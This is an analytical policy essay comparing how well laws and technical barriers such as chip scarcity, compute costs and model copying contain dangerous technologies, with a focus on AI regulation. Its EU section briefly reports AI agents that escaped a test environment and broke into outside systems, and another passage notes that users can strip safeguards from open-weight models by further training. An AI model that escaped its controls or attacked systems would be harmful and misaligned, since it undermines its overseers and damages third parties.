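Prominent exits make treaties look more fragile than they are. Schmidt counted 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, but only 572 unilateral exits, or about one for every 130 ratifications. In *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, Bang-Jensen counted over 4,800 withdrawals of all kinds between 1919 and 2019. States left security agreements less often than economic, labour or environmental ones. Many exits are not hostile to cooperation. Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan are among the countries that leave treaties most often, and some withdrawals only drop outdated rules.

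Even if each member is unlikely to leave a treaty, the chance that at least one will leave can be high. If the average ratification in Schmidt's data had been in force for 20 years, a given member would have about a 0.04 percent chance of leaving in any year. With 190 members, the chance of at least one exit would be about 7 percent a year and slightly above 50 percent over a decade. The NPT has had fewer exits than this rate implies, with one announced withdrawal in 56 years. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that one member's departure is seldom a sign that an organisation is about to collapse, although several departures can be lethal. A single exit does little damage to most treaties, but it may do serious harm when the treaty covers a weapon that could kill millions.

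The effect of a withdrawal also depends on which state leaves. The *ExitUS Dataset* lists more than 160 occasions since 1945 on which the United States withdrew its support from an international agreement or organisation. A treaty that relies on American sanctions for enforcement could lose much of its strength if the United States withdrew support, even if nearly all its members remained.

Bang-Jensen's findings also suggest that making a treaty stronger can make it less durable. Treaties with precise rules, and treaties that delegate authority to an outside body, lose members more often. One reason is "pragmatic exit", Bang-Jensen's term for a state leaving to escape the consequences of a violation. Burundi, for example, left the International Criminal Court as its conflict with the court grew. Hoffman and colleagues found that treaties need enforcement to be effective, but enforcement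 also gives states that break the rules a reason to leave. Dispute settlement procedures may help, because Bang-Jensen associates them with fewer exits.

Constitutions are a useful comparison because their drafters usually mean them to last. Only half survive more than nineteen years, according to the University of Illinois's summary of Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton's *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009). The publisher's summary of the same book gives nine years, which is hard to reconcile with the first figure. If the risk were the same every year, a constitution's annual chance of ending would be 3.6 percent using the nineteen-year figure and 7.4 percent using the nine-year figure. The Local reports that only 14 of about 900 constitutions have reached 100 years, though many of the others are less than a century old.

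Elkins and colleagues found in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (2007) that wars and other crises are among the reasons constitutions end. But a new constitution need not abolish ordinary law. France's Civil Code of 1804 has outlived at least half a dozen constitutions, and a revolutionary government has no obvious reason to legalise private stocks of nerve gas. Constitutional lifespans are therefore a better guide to how often political systems break down than to how long a weapons ban lasts. Norway's constitution has survived since 1814, which Ginsburg and Melton attribute mainly to how easy it is to amend. This complicates the third premise, because a law that legislators can change quickly may last longer than one they can only replace.

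### Encryption and the cost of copying

American export controls on encryption are an example of a legal constraint on something that costs nothing to copy. During the Cold War the United States classed encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence, just as exporting a tank did. The controls were workable while encryption depended on specialised machines and few people outside governments understood it. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method that let two people who had never met agree on a secret key. Banks and software companies soon needed strong encryption, and academics kept publishing more of it.

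In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free encryption program, and copies quickly spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years, then dropped the case without charges. Export controls covered software but not printed books, so his supporters published the program's code as a book, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer.

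Large companies obeyed the rules because they had more to lose. They sold foreign customers versions of their software with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one such key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 computers. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the 128-bit keys sold to Americans would have taken about 300 trillion trillion times as long.

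The Clinton administration tried to replace the failing law with a technical barrier. Its Clipper chip, announced in 1993, would have given telephones strong encryption while government agencies held a copy of every key. Hardly anyone wanted it, and the government abandoned it. In 1996 the administration moved commercial encryption off the munitions list, and a federal judge ruled that source code was protected speech. An appeals court reached the same conclusion in another case in 2000. By then the Commerce Department had dropped most of the remaining restrictions on retail and open-source software.

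The order of events fits Surden's argument better than the view that this law ended because it lost political support. Copying became easy first, the controls then failed to contain strong encryption for almost a decade while they were still in force, and repeal came last. Even if the law had kept all its supporters, it could not have recovered the copies.

US export controls did weaken the encryption that ordinary foreign users got in mainstream software, but anyone determined enough could download PGP. For a high-hazard technology, that would be a very bad result. In 2015, long after the controls were relaxed, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak keys and that an attacker could trick a modern browser into using one.

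### Restraint that does not depend on a barrier

Some prohibitions have lasted a long time. No state has left the Biological Weapons Convention in more than 50 years or the Chemical Weapons Convention in nearly 30, although several members have cheated. No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though the nuclear powers have never accepted a treaty that forbids it. Political scientists often call this restraint a taboo, though fear of retaliation explains part of it. If people follow a rule out of habit or revulsion as well as fear of punishment, the rule can survive a lapse in the law. The first premise would then be too narrow.

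The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected cases in which governments delayed, abandoned or never built a technology that looked promising. States undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and dropped most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological weapons, known as "death dust", even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and nobody built it. Maas argues that historians undercount such decisions because an unbuilt weapon leaves few traces, and that people later tend to assume it would never have worked.

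Even so, the catalogue gives only limited support to the case for legal constraints. Governments dropped many of the projects because of cost, technical doubts or infighting between departments. Nuclear-powered aircraft, for instance, were expensive and would have carried reactors over populated areas. Maas recognises that the motives are often hard to establish, and he thinks concern about risk, treaty commitments or public opinion was decisive in only a few cases. The cases do weaken the inference that a state will build a technology if it can and no law forbids it. They are much weaker evidence about terrorist groups, whose abandoned plans are even harder to study and who may not share a government's reasons for stopping.

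### Restoring what has lapsed

A government can pass a repealed law again, but a latent barrier that has fallen usually cannot be restored. Nobody can make DNA sequencing expensive again or recall every copy of PGP. The status of the American rules on screening DNA orders became uncertain in May 2025, but stronger rules replaced them 18 months later.

A calculation shows how much the ability to restore a law might matter. Suppose a law has a 2 percent chance of collapsing in any year, and a collapsed law has a 20 percent chance of being back in force a year later. The law would then last 50 years on average and stay lapsed for five, so in the long run it would be in force about 91 percent of the time. A technical barrier that fails permanently gives no protection afterwards.

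The weak point of this reply is what happens during the five years. If Finland rejoined the landmine convention, it could dig up its mines, at some cost. But inspectors who returned to Iran would have to reconstruct where its uranium had been, and might never be sure they had found it all. A state that built a bomb during a lapse would still have it after the law was restored. Restoring a law is most useful when the technical barrier is high enough that nobody can do much during the lapse.

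### Why the answer depends on the period

A law and a latent barrier tend to fail in different patterns. For a law, the natural measure is the hazard, which Elkins, in *Are constitutions like marriage* (2009), uses for constitutions: the chance of ending in a given year for one that has survived until then. If the hazard is always 2 percent, the chance that a law is still in force after t years is

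S(t) = 0.98^t.

This falls to one half after about 34 years, which is the law's half-life, and to 36 percent after 50 years.

The 2 percent figure is an assumption, but the history of arms control suggests it is reasonable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted 30 years, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles 31, and START I and New START 15 each. The NPT, the BWC and the CWC have together been in force for about 138 years without collapsing. Four treaties therefore ended in roughly 229 treaty-years, a rate of a little under 2 percent a year. A different choice of treaties would give a different rate, and two of the four that ended were always due to expire.

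A latent barrier usually holds almost completely until some group can afford to cross it, and then fails abruptly. In the earlier example of a project that cost 100 times a group's budget, the barrier failed after about 13, 33 or 66 years, depending on how fast the cost fell. The middle column below shows the case where failure at 33 years is certain. The last column gives all three dates equal probability, because the rate is usually unknown in advance.

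| Years from now | Law with a 2% yearly hazard | Barrier known to fail after 33 years | Barrier that fails after 13, 33 or 66 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 67% | 100% | 67% |
| 30 | 55% | 100% | 67% |
| 40 | 45% | 0% | 33% |
| 50 | 36% | 0% | 33% |
| 70 | 24% | 0% | 0% |

If the failure date is known, the barrier is the better safeguard for 33 years and worthless afterwards. If the date is uncertain, the barrier offers more protection than the law after ten years, the same after 20, more after 30 and less after 40. In that case, the barrier provides an average of 24.4 years of protection over the first 30 years, and the law provides 22.5. Over a century, the law provides about 43 years and the barrier about 38. Surden and his opponents can therefore both be right if one side is thinking about the next few decades and the other about the next century.

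The percentages for the law are only the chance that it still exists, and a law in force can be broken. The Soviet Union, for example, ran a biological weapons programme for years under a treaty that banned it. A high technical barrier stops nearly everyone, so accounting for how well each safeguard works would favour the barrier in the early decades and matter less once the barrier had fallen.

Assuming that laws fail at a constant rate is also too simple. Bang-Jensen found that treaty exits peak in periods of global transition, such as the end of the Cold War, so several laws may fail together when governments need them most. New laws may also be more likely to fail than old ones. Ginsburg told the Illinois News Bureau that constitutions suffer "a lot of infant mortality".

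The age of a law can therefore be evidence of how long it will last. Suppose half of all new laws are fragile, with a hazard of 3.5 percent a year, and half are robust, with a hazard of 0.5 percent. The average hazard is 2 percent. If every law had that hazard, 36 percent would survive 50 years, but in this mix 47 percent do, because the robust ones persist. Of those survivors, 82 percent are robust, and their average hazard is about 1 percent. A latent barrier's age is not evidence that it will last if the cost of overcoming it has been falling all that time.

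## Compute, chips and expertise as barriers to advanced AI

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time, come from a small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China. The high cost of training one is largely a latent barrier, but a finished model is a computer file that anyone who obtains it can copy. The height of the barrier therefore depends on whether someone wants to build the best model, match an older one, or only run a model trained by somebody else.

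Developers train a model by feeding it text and other data and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), such as single additions or multiplications, that this takes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, and the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year.

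### What it takes to train a model

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) names four resources that governments or companies could restrict: compute, algorithmic insights, data and talent. Compute requires chips, electricity and money. The table gives rough amounts of each, assuming that a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, and costs $2 an hour to rent. These figures are about right for Nvidia's H100, released in 2022.

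| Training compute | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Electricity | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | $14 million |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 145,000 | 200 megawatts | $700 million |

Published figures for real models are of a similar magnitude. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, compares DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.8 million chip-hours to train, with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.8 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the training runs would cost about $5.6 million and $62 million. These sums cover only the final training run and leave out salaries, data and failed experiments.

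Electricity is a barrier only to the largest training runs. An ordinary commercial data centre can supply 4 megawatts, but a developer that needs 200 megawatts in one place may wait years for a grid connection or have to build its own generators. A 200-megawatt site is also hard to hide, since it uses about a fifth as much power as the Soviet enrichment plant whose power use Charles Reeves estimated from a magazine photograph.

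Data is a weaker barrier than chips, though an increasingly expensive one. Much of it is public text that anyone can copy. But training datasets have grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and developers now also pay experts to write examples and build practice tasks for their models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions of dollars.

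Expertise is harder to assess as a barrier. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that the headcount of AI laboratories has grown by roughly 140 percent a year since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Companies that can hire this fast are evidently finding or training the people they need, so expertise in general is not very scarce, though experience with the largest training runs probably is. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many new methods look good at small scale but not at large scale. Engineers can learn which ones work only by trying them on many chips, much as weapons designers relied on nuclear tests to check their judgement. A shortage of chips therefore also limits how many engineers can gain this experience.

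### Why so few companies make advanced chips

Three companies dominate the supply of AI chips (AI Frontiers, *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, 2025). Nvidia, a US company, designs most of them. The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the most advanced ones for Nvidia and its rivals. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only manufacturer of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on silicon.

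Advanced chip manufacturing is so concentrated because it combines all the technical barriers that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The equipment is expensive, and one advanced factory can cost $20 billion or more. Manufacturing also depends on tacit knowledge. A chip goes through hundreds of steps, and a small error in any of them can ruin it, so a new factory's staff may spend years learning to produce enough working chips to make a profit. A competitor also has to find enough customers to pay for the factory and catch up with a leader that is still improving. Governments have added legal constraints, including export controls on the chips and the machines used to make them.

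Advanced chips are harder for a country to make on its own than enriched uranium. Kemp thinks nearly every state could build a basic centrifuge without outside help, but no country has yet produced the most advanced chips entirely on its own. AI Frontiers predicts that the concentration of chipmaking will be temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to learn the same skills. It also cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Smuggling weakens any policy that relies on knowing where the chips are, but it leaves the manufacturing barrier in place because the smugglers still depend on TSMC's output.

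### Reaching the frontier and reaching a fixed capability

The cost of training a frontier model has been rising because frontier developers spend more on compute every year. The cost of training a model as good as last year's frontier model has been falling because everyone gets better at using compute.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation each year. If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, the cost of the largest run rises by a factor of 5/1.3, or about 3.8, a year. The cost of reaching a fixed capability falls, because better methods reduce the compute needed and cheaper hardware reduces the price of that compute. If the methods improve threefold a year, this cost falls by a factor of 3 × 1.3, or 3.9, a year. The table starts both kinds of run at $700 million.

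| Years from now | Largest run | Same capability, methods improve 3-fold a year | Same capability, methods improve 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 million | $700 million | $700 million |
| 1 | $2.7 billion | $180 million | $90 million |
| 2 | $10 billion | $46 million | $12 million |
| 3 | $40 billion | $12 million | $1.5 million |

The frontier column may rise too steeply, because even the richest companies could not keep up such growth for long. Epoch AI also notes that capabilities had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Compute alone does not determine capability, since a well-designed model can beat one trained with several times more compute.

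Better methods do not necessarily help a small developer reach the frontier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that if a new method helps everyone equally, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute still has a tenth. Only methods that help developers with little compute more than those with a lot narrow the gap.

For safety, the falling cost of reaching a given capability usually matters more than the high cost of building frontier models. A model that could help someone make a pandemic virus would be no less dangerous after a better model came out. The high cost of frontier models limits who reaches such a capability first and gives governments a short list of companies to watch, but it does not limit who reaches the same capability a few years later.

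### How fast better methods cut the compute needed

Algorithmic efficiency is the factor by which better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given capability. An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving about every 16 months.

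Language models have improved faster. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations of how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. It estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, which is usually rounded to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and reason through problems.

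A later estimate is twice as high. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability score, C. They assumed that

C = k × log(F) + b,

where F is training compute, k is how strongly capability responds to compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). They estimated Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, which gives exp(1.77), or about 6.

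Their range runs from 1 to 50 times a year, and a value of 1 would mean that better methods are not lowering the barrier at all. The range is wide mainly because k is so uncertain. To measure k, they needed groups of models that a developer had trained in the same way with different amounts of compute. They had only three such groups, all from Meta's Llama series and with four models each. The first two implied that efficiency improves 5-fold and 4-fold a year, but the third implied 20-fold.

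The highest of these estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Scher took a series of scores on a benchmark index and measured how quickly the least compute any model had used to reach each score fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the scores was a 16-fold reduction per year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

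This method is simple, but a few unusual models can distort it. The rate at one score was about 30,000 times a year. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach that score, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with much less compute. Grok 3 had probably used more compute than it needed, since methods had not improved tenfold in a week. After a reader objected, Scher removed Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, which lowered the average to 44 but left the median at 16. His overall estimate is 20 times a year, with an 80 percent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200.

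The estimates also differ because Scher included distilled models, which learn from the output of a stronger model, whereas Ho and colleagues tried to exclude them in the 2025 paper. Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI describes an early example in which a distilled model kept 97 percent of the original's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Including such models makes sense for judging how easily other developers can catch up, because those developers will use whatever models are available. But distillation saves compute only if somebody has already trained the stronger model.

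Scher also scored reasoning models at their highest effort. These models do more calculation each time they answer, which offsets part of the apparent saving in training. Newer models may also do well on benchmarks partly because developers have trained for them. Both effects probably make the figure of 60 too high. The figure of 3 is probably too low for training as a whole, because it leaves out post-training. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, whose author had worked on earlier estimates, gives a guess of about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50.

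Any steady yearly rate of algorithmic progress may be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares older language models with the transformer, the design behind nearly all current ones. The transformer needed about 6 times less compute in very small experiments and 26 times less in experiments 30 times larger. If the saving kept growing with scale, it would exceed 20,000-fold at 10^23 FLOP, although that is far beyond the scale tested. Most of the gain came from two changes, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and data. The compute needed for a capability may therefore fall in jumps, as the cost of uranium enrichment did when centrifuges replaced gaseous diffusion.

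### A legal threshold written in FLOP

Some AI laws apply only to models above a certain amount of training compute, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model that took C FLOP, the law applies above L FLOP, and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of g each year. The capability falls below the threshold after

t = log(C/L) / log(g)

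years. If C is 5 × 10^26 and L is 10^25, the compute needed has to fall 50-fold.

| Yearly improvement in methods (g) | Source of the estimate | Years until the capability falls below 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3.6 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.2 |
| 10 | Epoch AI author's guess | 1.7 |
| 16 | MIRI, median | 1.4 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 1.0 |

After that date, a new developer could train an equally capable model without coming under the law. A law based on FLOP therefore weakens as fast as the technical barrier that FLOP measures. In the terms of the erosion argument, the law remains in force, unchanged, but is no longer effective.

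In one recent case, the compute needed to reach a given capability apparently fell faster than in any row of the table, dropping 86-fold in under seven months. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, though it marks this figure as speculative. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which took about 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored slightly higher on Epoch's capability index (148.2 compared with 147.4). But OpenAI's GPT-5 had already scored higher than both in August 2025 with roughly 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP (also speculative), so Grok 4, like Grok 3, had probably used far more compute than its capability required. This makes little difference for the law, because legislators who base a threshold on the compute the first developer used may still overestimate what the second one will need and set the threshold too high.

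They could lower the threshold every year to keep up. At a factor of 3 per year, it would have to fall 27-fold in three years, to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP. A run of that size would cost about $500,000 at the rental price used above, so the law would cover many universities and small companies, most of them doing nothing dangerous. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reaches a similar conclusion about monitoring, which would have to cover a growing share of the world's compute or start out very broad.

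In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue, more basically, that regulators like compute and model size because both are easy to define and measure, but that neither is a good guide to the harm a model might do in a particular use. They would regulate uses and effects instead. That approach makes sense for harms such as unfair hiring, where an employer can be held responsible for how it uses the model. It works less well if the worst user is a terrorist whom no regulator can supervise. A compute threshold at least applies before the model exists, when the developer may be the only party the law can reach.

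### What copying changes

Most people who want a capability can wait for someone else to train a model that has it, a possibility the calculations so far have left out. An open-weight model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, for example, has 235 billion parameters, which take up 235 gigabytes at one byte each and fit on a cheap portable drive.

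Running a model takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to train it. Epoch AI estimates that Qwen3-235B took 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. It uses 22 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), and each of those takes about two operations. A task of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a book, needs about 4.4 × 10^15 FLOP, or roughly one billionth of the training compute. A user needs a few powerful chips to hold the model in memory but can rent them by the hour. Smaller models need less hardware. As of August 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that run on a consumer graphics card had matched frontier performance within a year.

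Before a model's weights are released, about as many actors have its capability as could afford to train it. Afterwards, anyone who can rent a few chips has it, and that group may be thousands of times larger. In the simple risk model used earlier, risk rises roughly in proportion to the number of actors. The change takes a day, and nobody can reverse it, just as the US government could not recall the copies of PGP.

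A user who downloads a model also controls its restrictions. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that people can easily and cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further on harmful data. Anderljung and Hazell report that users of an early version of the image generator Stable Diffusion could turn off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

How long this takes depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months in October 2025. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January. Its later estimates for particular skills are longer, at about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly in September 2026 and six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October.

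These figures measure different abilities, so they do not show that the lag has lengthened. A second index gave a broadly similar result to Epoch's in June 2026, when *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. But *How far behind are open models* compared results on public and private tests and found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, a four-month lag might really be seven or eight months.

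Even eight months is shorter than any of the times in the threshold table. Someone who wants last year's best capabilities will therefore usually get them sooner by downloading a model than by waiting for training to become cheap. Open-weight models can now also do real harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that one of them, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. This was easier than finding new flaws, because the fixes strongly hinted at where the flaws were.

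Open-weight models lag behind frontier models partly because their developers have less compute and partly because the companies with the best models choose not to publish them. A company could publish a frontier model's weights at any time, which would eliminate the lag for that model. A thief who stole the weights could also publish them, or could secretly keep them for private use.

Scarce chips still limit what people can do with a copy of a model. A few rented chips are enough for one user to ask a stolen model for advice, but a government would need a large data centre to run a million copies at once. Chip scarcity therefore remains useful against misuse that requires a great deal of computation, but does very little where a single good answer is enough. The trial in which chatbots failed to help novices with the core laboratory tasks suggests that advice alone was not enough in mid-2025,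 but chip scarcity did not cause that result.

### Is compute the fissile material of AI?

Several prominent people have compared controlling AI to controlling nuclear technology. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's leaders have cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as an example to follow, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed an equivalent agency for AI. The comparison is attractive because, if AI depends on chips as nuclear bombs depend on fissile material, inspectors could count chips and leave most research alone.

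Klyman and Piliero accept part of the comparison. Both technologies need finite physical inputs, and few actors can get enough of them. They estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's compute. But they consider the differences more important, and most of these concern the finished model rather than the chips.

| | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Trained model |
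|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Most governments, if Kemp is right | Very few companies | Anyone who can pay for the training |
| Can people copy it? | No | No | Yes, at almost no cost |
| How much a user needs | An amount that physics largely fixes | Less each year for a given capability | One copy |
| Harmless uses | Mostly reactors and research | Nearly any kind of computing | Nearly any kind of office or research work |

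AI Frontiers rejects the analogy more firmly. It argues that AI has no input that suppliers can withhold as they withhold plutonium or enriched uranium, because chips get past controls, rivals will learn to make them, and better methods reduce the need for them. This understates how hard the most advanced chips are to make. The point about better methods is much stronger, because compute inspectors would have to keep lowering the amount they track from the start. The IAEA, by contrast, has for decades used the same figures for how much material might be enough for a bomb. If that amount fell by two-thirds each year, what inspectors now treat as one bomb's worth would be enough for 27 bombs after three years, and they would have to start counting quantities they now ignore.

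Both articles also point out that AI is useful for almost everything. Klyman and Piliero contrast this with nuclear power, where a country can run its reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade. An inspector has good reason to be suspicious of bomb-grade uranium but learns very little from finding 10,000 AI chips, since the same model can help a chemist design a drug or a poison. Most AI developers are also private companies. Klyman and Piliero cite a count of notable machine learning models from 2023, in which 51 came from firms and two from governments.

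The third difference AI Frontiers gives is that the value of a nuclear weapon is binary, because a state either has one or does not, while AI becomes more useful by degrees. This fairly describes economic and military competition, where an old model is worth less than a new one, but it is less true of catastrophic misuse. If a terrorist group needs a certain level of help to make a pathogen, a model either provides that help or doesn't, and one that does remains dangerous even when it is old.

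The nuclear analogy applies best to detecting who is about to train a new frontier model. Training one takes chips that only a few companies can make and a site that uses as much electricity as a small city, so inspectors would have something to look for, as they do with large enrichment plants. The analogy fails once the weights are public, because people can then copy the model without training it again, whereas each additional bomb needs as much fissile material as the first.

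## Legal rules and engineered barriers for advanced AI

Nobody can take back a model once its weights are public, so safeguards have to work earlier. They can work before training, while a developer still needs thousands of scarce chips, or before release, while only the developer has the weights. AI laws mostly bind developers, and export controls mostly bind chip sellers. Researchers have proposed engineered barriers that protect the weights, limit what a model learns or build restrictions into the chips.

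### Laws that bind developers

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The rules apply to anyone who offers such a model in the EU, even from abroad. According to the Arabic news site Arab48 (2026), every developer must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), and the European Commission can designate other models. Open-weight models without systemic risk are exempt from some of the documentation.

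These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. By Becker's condition, that fine would not deter the company from skipping a safety test if it expected to gain €1 billion by doing so.

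The power to remove a model from the market is a stronger threat, because it also takes away the gain. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman who said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Such an order could work well for a model that customers use through the developer's servers. For an open-weight model, a recall order could stop the developer from distributing it but could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

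The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions in late August 2026, after several failures of control over the summer. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent left its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that three Anthropic models broke into the systems of three organisations. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office asked some developers about security and outside testing, and asked more than 30 companies for training-data summaries they had not published. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate a model itself. These requests come before any formal investigation, so they are little evidence of how willing the Commission is to impose fines.

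The United States has no comparable federal statute, but some states have passed their own. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers similar companies but requires them to report incidents within 72 hours. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

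| Rule | Who must comply | What triggers it | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | Developers that offer a general-purpose model in the EU | Offering the model | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Developers of the most capable models | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | European Commission | The same fine, or removal from the market |
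| California | Frontier developers, mainly those with revenue above $500 million | 10^26 FLOP | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | 10^26 FLOP | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| US chip export controls | Exporters and resellers | The chip's performance, its destination and the customer's headquarters | Bureau of Industry and Security | Fines, prison and loss of export rights |

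The state penalties are small. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million. The thresholds also miss some capable models, such as Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates is below both the European and Californian thresholds.

None of these laws requires a regulator to approve a training run in advance, the way the NRC must approve the purchase of radioactive material. They mainly help officials find out what a developer is doing. The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override those laws with a federal statute.

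### Promises without penalties

Companies have also made voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force.

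A company can easily withdraw a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reports that the company dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company might only let a less careful rival overtake it, but a promise to pause is also most needed when companies are competing.

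A law can make a voluntary commitment somewhat firmer. California can penalise a large developer that ignores its own published framework, but the developer may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that had promised to pause could therefore openly drop that promise without penalty. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is also voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they are meeting binding duties.

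### Chip export controls and their reversals

American export controls are the main legal constraint on AI chips. Sellers must get a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) before exporting advanced chips to certain countries or to companies headquartered in China and other restricted countries.

The US government has changed direction at least four times in under two years. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export licensing to most of the world and covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. In September it extended export restrictions to firms owned by blacklisted companies, but in November the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the September rule for a year.

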